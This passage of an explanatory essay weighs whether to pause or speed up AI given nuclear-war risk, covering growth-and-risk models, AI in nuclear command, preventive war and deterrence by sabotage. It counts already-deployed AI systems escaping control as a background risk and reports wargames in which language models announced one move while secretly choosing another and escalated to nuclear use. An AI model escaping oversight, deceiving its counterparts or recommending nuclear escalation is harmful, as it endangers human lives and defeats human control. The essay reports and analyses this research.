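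Existing AI systems can also be part of the background risk. In Gan's model, a pause stops the danger that comes from building stronger AI, but systems already running can still escape control. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent risk over 18 months and fits the value of safety research to the Project's judgement that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. On these assumptions, an extra month of pause at the start removes about 0.119 from that total, and the AI systems in use during that month add back about 0.002.

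Gan leaves out nuclear war. Adding Macias's figure of 0.67 percent a year raises the risk by 0.0006 a month, which is about a quarter of what the existing AI systems contribute and a two-hundredth of the benefit. Nuclear risk therefore hardly affects the value of an early pause in this scenario. Just before month 16 of the 18, the existing AI becomes so dangerous that pausing for another month does more harm than good. These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

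### What if the delay is wasted, or nobody controls it?

The rule also assumes that people use the extra time to make AI safer. If a pause halved the amount of useful safety research, *r* would halve as well. A badly designed pause could even raise *p*. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen. For example, a pause might drive the work into secret military programmes, or let computer hardware improve so much that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

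He also thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have a nearly finished system to study. If so, a year's delay at that stage is worth more than a year's delay now, and the best plan could be to move quickly at first and pause just before launch. In that case *r* would not be constant, and the simple rule could mislead, because a year that seems wasted might lead to much more productive ones.

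The most doubtful assumption is that a single decision-maker picks the date on behalf of humanity. A company or country in the lead can wait only until someone else catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader pausing alone could wait at most about 12 months, though this mostly reflects its assumption that a rival would need a year to catch up. Waiting 15 years, let alone 55, would require an agreement that nearly every capable developer kept.

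Governments may also use a different *d*. A nuclear war that destroyed one country might leave humanity's prospects intact, but that country's leaders would probably count it as the end. If they put the yearly chance of such a war at 0.5 percent and AI risk was falling at 10 percent a year, then under the rule they would launch once AI risk fell below 4.8 percent. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.004 percent, the threshold is 0.04 percent. Such a government could therefore accept over 100 times as much AI risk as humanity should, even if it judged its own interests correctly. Safety research that lowered the risk from 10 to 4 percent might lead it to launch decades too early for humanity.

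Competition can make this worse. Suppose two rivals are close to building a superintelligence, and each launch would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. If each rival is sure that the other will launch if it does not, waiting gives up the prize without reducing the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) formally models such a race and finds that the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect either side's decision about whether to wait.

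Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and pausing makes a state's own development safe. If both states think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing the race, each prefers to pause. The two models differ mainly over whether one side's restraint lowers the danger. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will launch regardless, while Roussel and colleagues let each state choose whether to race. Even so, they find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, and that there currently seems to be little room for a mutual pause.

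## Does faster technological progress in general make survival more likely?

The launch-timing rule covers only when to launch one machine, and it treats the background risk as fixed. A broader question is whether faster technological progress in general makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who also writes about the race to superintelligence, argue that it usually makes one less likely. Aschenbrenner summed up an earlier version of the argument in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". If this holds for AI, it gives Macias a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on AGI being good at keeping the peace.

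### Risk as the area under a curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the graph of the hazard rate over time the hazard curve. The area under it, from now into the indefinite future, is what they call cumulative risk. If cumulative risk is *X*, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−*X*). That chance is about 90 percent if *X* is 0.1, 37 percent if *X* is 1, and zero if *X* is infinite.

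In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the world's level of technology, *A*. This level includes protective inventions as well as dangerous ones, so a step forward might bring both a new way to engineer viruses and a new vaccine. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level exactly once. One can therefore add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

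*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here δ(*A*) is the hazard at technology level *A*, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which technology advances at that level. Speed is in the denominator because a world that advances faster spends less time at each level. Doubling the speed through a range of levels halves the risk from that range.

Suppose nuclear weapons are the only danger and technology has three stages. In the first, today's stage, existential risk from nuclear war is 0.004 percent a year, the working figure. In the second, better sensors make missile submarines easier to find, and the risk rises to 0.01 percent a year. In the third, reliable verification lets states disarm, and the risk falls to zero.

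| Stage | Hazard per year | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's technology | 0.004% | 50 years, 0.2% risk | 25 years, 0.1% risk |
| Submarines easier to find | 0.01% | 50 years, 0.5% risk | 25 years, 0.25% risk |
| Disarmament | 0 | No further risk | No further risk |
| Total | | 0.7% | 0.35% |

Doubling the pace halves the total risk but makes the world more dangerous for a while. By year 50, the faster world has faced a cumulative risk of 0.35 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the slower one. The faster world is then out of danger, while the slower one still has its most dangerous 50 years ahead. People living through the faster world's first 50 years could still reasonably think that acceleration had been a mistake.

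This example assumes that long-term survival is possible. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the area is infinite, and catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary burst of speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this model such a burst either lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged.

That conclusion considers whether a catastrophe ever happens, but not when. A world with a permanent hazard of 0.01 percent a year lasts 10,000 years on average, while one with a permanent hazard of 1 percent lasts 100. Both are certain to end, but most people would much rather live in the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain anyway. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord argues that if faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, advancing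 everything by a year means losing a year at today's quality of life and gaining nothing at the end. Ord lists nuclear war among the endings that progress could bring forward, though he takes no position on how humanity will end.

### How dangerous is standing still?

If technology stopped for good at a level with any hazard, catastrophe would be certain, even if further progress could have made the world safe. Going backwards would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

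This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it would be safe to stop at today's technology, but its importance depends on the size of the hazard. At 0.004 percent a year, a world with frozen technology would take about 17,000 years to reach an even chance of catastrophe, and 175 years to accumulate the 0.7 percent risk that normal progress brings within a century in the example. A ten-year freeze would add about 0.04 percentage points of risk. The danger of stagnation is therefore a strong reason not to halt progress permanently, but a weak reason not to delay it by a decade.

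### Why richer societies might pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an "existential risk Kuznets curve" to explain why the hazard might eventually fall. They adapt it from the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra output.

In this version of the model, the level of technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the fraction *x* that they do consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, with β greater than α.

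In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend the entire gain on safety, *x* is one half and the hazard halves. They could also split the gain, consuming about 41 percent more than before while the hazard stays the same.

A poor society chooses extra consumption over safety because another dollar matters a great deal to it. As it gets richer, it gains less from another dollar and has more to lose if civilisation ends, so it spends more on safety. Whether it spends enough depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Another dollar is worth 1/2^γ as much to someone twice as rich. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, meaning that doubling a person's wealth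 more than halves the value of another dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, at which another dollar is worth about 35 percent as much to someone twice as rich.

Besides shortening the dangerous stages, growth then reduces risk by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to be careful. People who expect growth also have a more valuable future to protect, which justifies spending more on safety now.

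The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard from all human causes reaches about 0.1 percent a year today, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and starts to fall around 2049. From today onward, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The authors chose the date of the peak to make the illustration clear, not as a forecast, and their hazard is 25 times the working figure for nuclear war alone.

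The simulated hazard also falls slowly, in the long run by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Growth has to continue at a good pace throughout. If technology eventually grew by the same amount each year, instead of the same percentage, catastrophe would become certain.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilisations face once they have the technology to destroy themselves. Applied to humanity, the hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if we survive this period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who rely on this hypothesis have given little reason to believe it. They usually think risk is high because new technology has made destruction easier. But future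 technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

Thorstad also shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on the hypothesis. Suppose existential risk is 20 percent a century, and someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth 160 extra centuries of human life. It is worth only a tenth of a century if the high risk lasts 50 centuries.

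He considers Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but still doubts it. In that version consumption drove the risk, whereas people who worry about AI or engineered pandemics mostly blame technology itself. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And because safety is a global public good, each country would prefer that others pay for it, so the world is likely to spend too little on it.

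Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) partly agree. In slides for a talk that January, they called the time of perils a claim "defended surprisingly little, for its importance". They believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. It does resolve his complaint about consumption, because technology raises the hazard directly in the new model.

It deals less well with dangerous safety research. By setting β greater than α, it assumes that a society can always lower its hazard by spending all its gains from new technology on protection. The main reason given is that if β were not greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, so the pace of growth would make no difference. That explains the choice of case, but it isn't evidence that the real world fits it.

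They also admit that the Kuznets result assumes optimal policy, and cite research finding that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the curve from turning down. Nuclear weapons show how this can happen. The United States, then the richest country in the world, built tens of thousands of warheads because it feared the Soviet Union, and its wealth helped pay for them. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, which suggests that relations between rivals mattered more than income.

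*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the data consistent with the idea that wealth leads to caution, but takes that idea as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth.

### When protection does not speed up

In the simple model, everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve at the same pace however fast technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a protective factor of 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster, in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

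The same thing could happen with nuclear weapons. Suppose sensors that can find missile submarines will arrive in 30 years, and a treaty to limit their use will take 40 years to negotiate. The world then faces ten dangerous years between the two. If everything happens twice as fast, the sensors arrive after 15 years and the treaty after 20, so the dangerous period shrinks to five years. If only the technology speeds up, the sensors arrive after 15 years but the treaty still takes 40, and the dangerous period grows to 25 years.

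### When the danger comes from the step itself

The model so far covers only state risk. The economist Charles Jones has instead compared technological progress to Russian roulette, in which each new technology brings its own chance of disaster. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent risk together carry a risk of about 10 percent, whether people run them over ten years or five. Only cancelling some of them would lower the total.

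Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. In Jones's case, ζ is 1. If ζ is 2, perhaps because simultaneous experiments overwhelm the people checking them, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard but only halves the time needed for the same progress. The cumulative hazard doubles, and the chance of disaster in the example rises from about 10 to 18 percent. If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces the cumulative hazard.

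Good policy can make faster technological progress less dangerous. With the simulation's values of β and γ, and once society is paying for safety, brief accelerations lower the risk as long as ζ is below 5. But this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses. It would not hold for protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. The paper also does not present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

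In the December 2025 version of the paper, which considers both kinds of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate is positive as long as there is any state risk.

The safest rate of progress can be positive but still much slower than today's. Suppose the world would take 100 years to cross a dangerous stretch of technology at today's pace, with ζ equal to 2 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.1. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year, it also adds 0.1 over the century, and today's pace is the safest. If state risk is only 0.004 percent a year, the safest pace is one-fifth of today's. The crossing then takes 500 years, and total cumulative risk falls from 0.104 to 0.04. These numbers are invented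 and leave out any policy response, but they show why a small nuclear hazard may justify only slow progress.

### Does speeding up AI alone meet the conditions?

Some readers have treated the paper as a case for faster AI in particular. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens the time we are exposed to AI risk. It concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

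The ten-step argument works if AI is mainly a state risk. If AI is mainly a transition risk, faster progress does not reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if safety research needs the time. A commenter in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety research more time.

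Gan applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting to AI alone and finds that slowing down can raise or lower the risk. One rule in his model reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which lengthens the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research provides protection, rules of this kind lower the chance by 15 to 71 points.

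AI is also unlikely to speed everything up evenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster gains in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Human thinking and institutional schedules would still slow political decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. A dangerous virus might therefore take days to design while its vaccine needed months of trials, much as in the authors' counterexample. The acceleration could be more balanced if AI also sped up safety research, inspections and diplomacy, but more capable AI doesn't guarantee that.

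If AI becomes the main source of progress in every field, slowing it would also delay vaccines and other protective technologies. An AI pause would then resemble the broad slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from reaching strict regulation sooner.

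### What the model adds to the nuclear argument

Macias can fairly use the model to argue against anyone who would halt technological progress forever or who assumes that waiting does no harm. The model also supports his narrower point that a temporary rise in danger doesn't prove acceleration was a mistake.

But Macias's argument depends above all on AGI ending nuclear danger, and the model includes no such event. In the Kuznets version, the hazard falls because rich societies gradually choose to pay for safety, which takes centuries in the paper's simulation. Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but leaves it aside as too complicated for his paper. Neither work therefore tests whether AGI would end nuclear danger.

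## Does AI itself make nuclear war more likely?

The timing rule treats the yearly risk of nuclear war as fixed while AI improves, which is probably wrong. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and pick targets, and governments worry that a rival will get far ahead in AI. If AI raises the risk of nuclear war before it can lower it, developing AI faster also brings some of that added risk sooner.

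### False alarms and faster decisions

An order to use nuclear weapons follows several steps: satellites and radars collect data, analysts turn the data into a warning, planners draw up options and a leader chooses. AI could be used at any of these steps. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. He worries that an error in one AI model could spread through the others, and that leaders short of time would trust a machine over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias.

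In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI judging only the sensor data would almost certainly have called the attack real, because a good training tape imitates exactly what the sensors would show. Somebody had to look beyond the data, as Petrov did in 1983 when he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles.

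On the other hand, AI could compare more sensors than people can and resolve conflicting signals sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much leaders come to trust the AI. Suppose a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and leaders would launch in response to one false alarm in 1,000. The chance of accidental war is then 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI that cut false alarms to one a century would lower this to 1 in 100,000 if leaders stayed as sceptical as before. If they trusted the better system enough to launch on one false alarm in 50, the chance would rise to 1 in 5,000. That trust would also be misplaced, because if the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, about ten of every eleven alarms from the better system would still be false.

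AI may also shorten decision times by improving weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), gliding hypersonic weapons use AI to steer around sensors and defences, so warning systems detect them later. This could cut the time for checking an attack and choosing a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The essay cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early and dropped them after days of discussion. But a government needs to decide within minutes only if it plans to launch on warning. One that relied on submarines and gave up its vulnerable silo missiles could wait even if its computers reported an attack.

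Some strategists want more AI in the planning stage. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) suggests using it to predict how an enemy would react, with people still making the decision. In Peters's example, American forces consider destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and a model estimates a 12 percent chance of a nuclear response. Such a forecast might stop a general from acting recklessly. But no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody could check whether the right figure was 12 percent or 40, and a precise number could make a strike look safer than it is.

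How far states have brought AI into nuclear command is partly secret. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use was almost certain. A year later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to interpret data from every branch of the armed forces and aims to include nuclear command and communications.

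### Finding the hidden weapons

Second-strike capability depends largely on hiding weapons. Submarines and missile trucks give off faint traces, such as sound or heat, and AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. If one side learned to track the other's hidden weapons, it might hope to destroy them all at once. Fearing this, the other side might raise its alert level, scatter its launchers or let local commanders fire without orders. Each step makes an accidental or hasty launch more likely, and a government might take them merely because it suspected its submarines could be tracked.

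A disarming strike is still extremely hard. If a country has ten hidden submarines and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent each, it rises to 90 percent. But against 100 missile trucks, even 99 percent each gives only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. This calculation may overstate the defender's safety because it assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A new way of detecting submarines or a break-in to the command network could expose the whole fleet at once. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that this probably wouldn't be enough for a disarming strike, because governments can keep command systems off outside networks and dozens of warheads would probably survive.

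AI could also strengthen missile defence, for example by telling warheads from decoys. A defence that stopped 80 percent of incoming warheads would let through 200 out of 1,000, but only two of the ten that might be left after a first strike. A reckless leader might accept two hits and strike first, and the enemy would know this. Countries with small arsenals, such as North Korea or Pakistan, have the most reason to worry.

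The main reason to doubt this mechanism is that physics limits what AI can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that if a submarine's traces vanish in the noise of the ocean, no algorithm will recover them. The hiding side can also use AI to design better decoys or plan safer patrols. Mobile missiles are easier to find, but the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is some evidence that finding them all is difficult. AI Frontiers describes months in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, but a disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed almost completely within minutes. For now, the danger seems to come more from states fearing the loss of their second-strike capability than from their actually losing it.

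### Attacking before a rival's AI is finished

War can also begin because a country expects to become much weaker. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 points by fighting. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 points from a war, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose one is about to build an AI that will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. Afterwards the other state could expect only 10 − 20 = −10 points from a war and would have to accept almost any terms. Its rival might promise to keep the even split, but nobody could enforce the promise, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The other state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 30 points.

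Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If a war would take 200 points from each side instead of 20, fighting now is worth −150, which is worse than complete surrender. This is the best reason to doubt that an AI lead would cause a war between nuclear powers. History offers some support, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb instead of attacking. The argument fails if leaders see losing the AI race as no better than a nuclear war, or if they think they can launch a limited attack without starting one.

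AI encourages the first belief more than most weapons do. China deters the United States with about a sixth as many warheads, but leaders tend to think that being behind in AI means losing everything, according to AI Frontiers. In September 2026 Trump said publicly that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese leader who believed him and thought such a lead would soon become permanent would have a motive to act early. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, but this is reassuring only if governments agree.

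Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the motive for preventive attack as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert interference, move on to cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them.

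Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that it gives each side a clear line whose crossing justifies a response. A company might cross the line to superintelligence during an ordinary training run without outsiders knowing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same point and adds that, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not rest on retaliation. The saboteur has to act before the harm occurs, on whatever its spies can find out, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM also assumes rivals can interrupt the work in time to prevent a superintelligence. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that the threats would never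 settle into a stable balance and would make miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would accept a rival gaining an insurmountable lead, so the urge to sabotage exists with or without a doctrine. They think agreed limits and other stabilising measures could make that urge less dangerous. They are probably right about the source of the tension. But a doctrine of preparing attacks on data centres inside nuclear-armed states could also make those attacks more likely, and the country under attack might not know how far they would go.

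Others would reduce the fear itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous for the United States. They want to make the US AI industry resilient, much as Cold War planners made nuclear forces able to survive an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favors mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. Both approaches are hard to reconcile with Macias's argument for haste, because the more decisive AGI seems, the more reason a rival has to strike before it arrives.

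### What language models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played 21 games in pairs, each leading a fictional nuclear superpower loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

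In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use on a battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it used them or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
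| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one.

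The rules probably explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and the victory conditions did not mention civilian deaths. A model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Some scenarios also described opportunities that might never return. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three.

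Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test with far more questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended a nuclear attack less than 2 percent of the time.

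This figure and the 95 percent measure different things. Payne counted whole games, which had about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of such games would include it. The scoring, the deadlines and the way each side reacted to the other could account for the gap between 47 and 95 percent.

The models' inconsistency is a more useful result for anyone considering them as advisers. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average model also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

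Neither experiment can show how often AI would cause a real war, partly because a recommendation does harm only if someone follows it. A multiple-choice question leaves out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information. Neither study ran human advisers through the same tests, so nobody knows whether people would have been calmer.

### Would leaders hand over the decision?

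Sceptics think leaders would never give a machine control over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers makes a good case that politicians who want to choose their own judges are unlikely to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. Armies want AI mainly for problems such as tracking thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners usually select in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

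President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) describes this as the first time the two countries had made this statement. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now promised something similar. In November 2026 Trump and Xi went further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of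 military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

These promises make an AI launching missiles by itself unlikely, but they cover only the final decision to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines a fully automated system that reads the sensors, decides that an attack is under way and gives the president a confident recommendation to retaliate. This would not break the promise, because a human makes the final decision, but the president would have no other information to base it on. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for very different systems. AI Frontiers is sceptical that machines will start a nuclear war, but it too believes that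 AI is making one more likely, through arms races, mistakes and shorter decision times.

If leaders are jealous enough of their power to keep AI away from the launch decision, as the sceptics say, they would also resist an AGI that tried to settle their disputes, take away their weapons or run the rest of their foreign policy. That makes the AGI governor in Macias's essay much less plausible, so his argument would have to rest on AGI as an adviser.

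### The timing rule when nuclear risk rises first

Suppose the existential risk from nuclear war stays at the working figure of 0.004 percent a year until AI reaches a certain level, then rises tenfold for ten years, and drops to zero when a superintelligence arrives. The dangerous decade lowers the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points. But each year of waiting before it begins lowers that chance by only 0.004 points, as under the original rule. The expected rise is therefore a reason to prepare before the dangerous stage, for example by making submarines harder to find or by agreeing on limits to AI in warning systems, and not a reason to hurry towards it.

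Once the dangerous stage has begun, crossing it in five years instead of ten would reduce nuclear risk by about 0.2 percentage points. But if the risk from AI itself starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching the AI after five years would leave that risk at about 5.9 percent, compared with 3.5 percent after ten. Launching earlier would therefore add about 2.4 points of AI risk, far more than the reduction in nuclear risk.

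Someone who thinks half of all large nuclear wars would be irreversible would put the annual risk of an irreversible one at 0.1 percent before the dangerous decade and 1 percent during it. Hurrying through that decade would then save about 4.7 percentage points, more than it loses. Waiting before entering it would still be better, as long as safety research made good progress in the meantime.

All this assumes that the danger depends on how advanced AI is, as it might with submarine detection. Preventive war is different because the motive comes largely from how fast one side pulls ahead. If AI improved slowly, a rival would have time to catch up or negotiate. Doubling the speed of progress could therefore raise the total risk even though it shortened the dangerous period.

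The hardest case is a pause just before launch, when safety research may achieve most, as Bostrom argues, but rivals might also be closest to attacking. With AI risk at 10 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the break-even background risk is about 1.1 percent a year. To raise the background risk to that level from 0.004 percent, AI would have to make nuclear war about 275 times as dangerous to humanity's future, or about 11 times if the starting risk were 0.1 percent. If safety research reduced AI risk by only 1 percent a year, those multiples would be about 28 and 1.1.

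Nobody has measured how much AI changes the yearly chance of nuclear war, so the size of these increases is a matter of judgement. Pausing development of new models wouldn't stop armed forces from finding new uses for the ones they already have. People who want to slow AI therefore can't assume that nuclear risk would stay at today's level during a pause.

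## Could AI help nuclear powers trust and check one another?

Governments could speed up the uses of AI that make nuclear war less likely, such as checking whether a rival is keeping to a treaty, and decide separately how fast to develop the rest. This applies differential technological development to AI itself and is a middle position between Macias's general acceleration and a general slowdown. It works only if people can tell the helpful uses from the dangerous ones.

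### Separating protective AI from the rest

Narrow tools are the easiest to separate from frontier AI, the most capable general systems. A program that counts bombers in radar images can't write software or design a virus, so a country could keep improving it while pausing frontier work. But some protective tools depend on general ability. If a system could draft a treaty in English and Russian, find its loopholes and predict which clauses each government would reject, it would probably also be good at persuasion and military planning. Developing it faster would speed up much of what a slowdown is supposed to delay.

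Even a narrow tool that counts missile launchers and roughly locates them can help both an inspector checking a limit and a general planning to destroy them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they take off, and reports that AI is increasingly used in systems that predict launches. Experts disagree about how much this matters. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median participant thought that easier detection of missile submarines would not change the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

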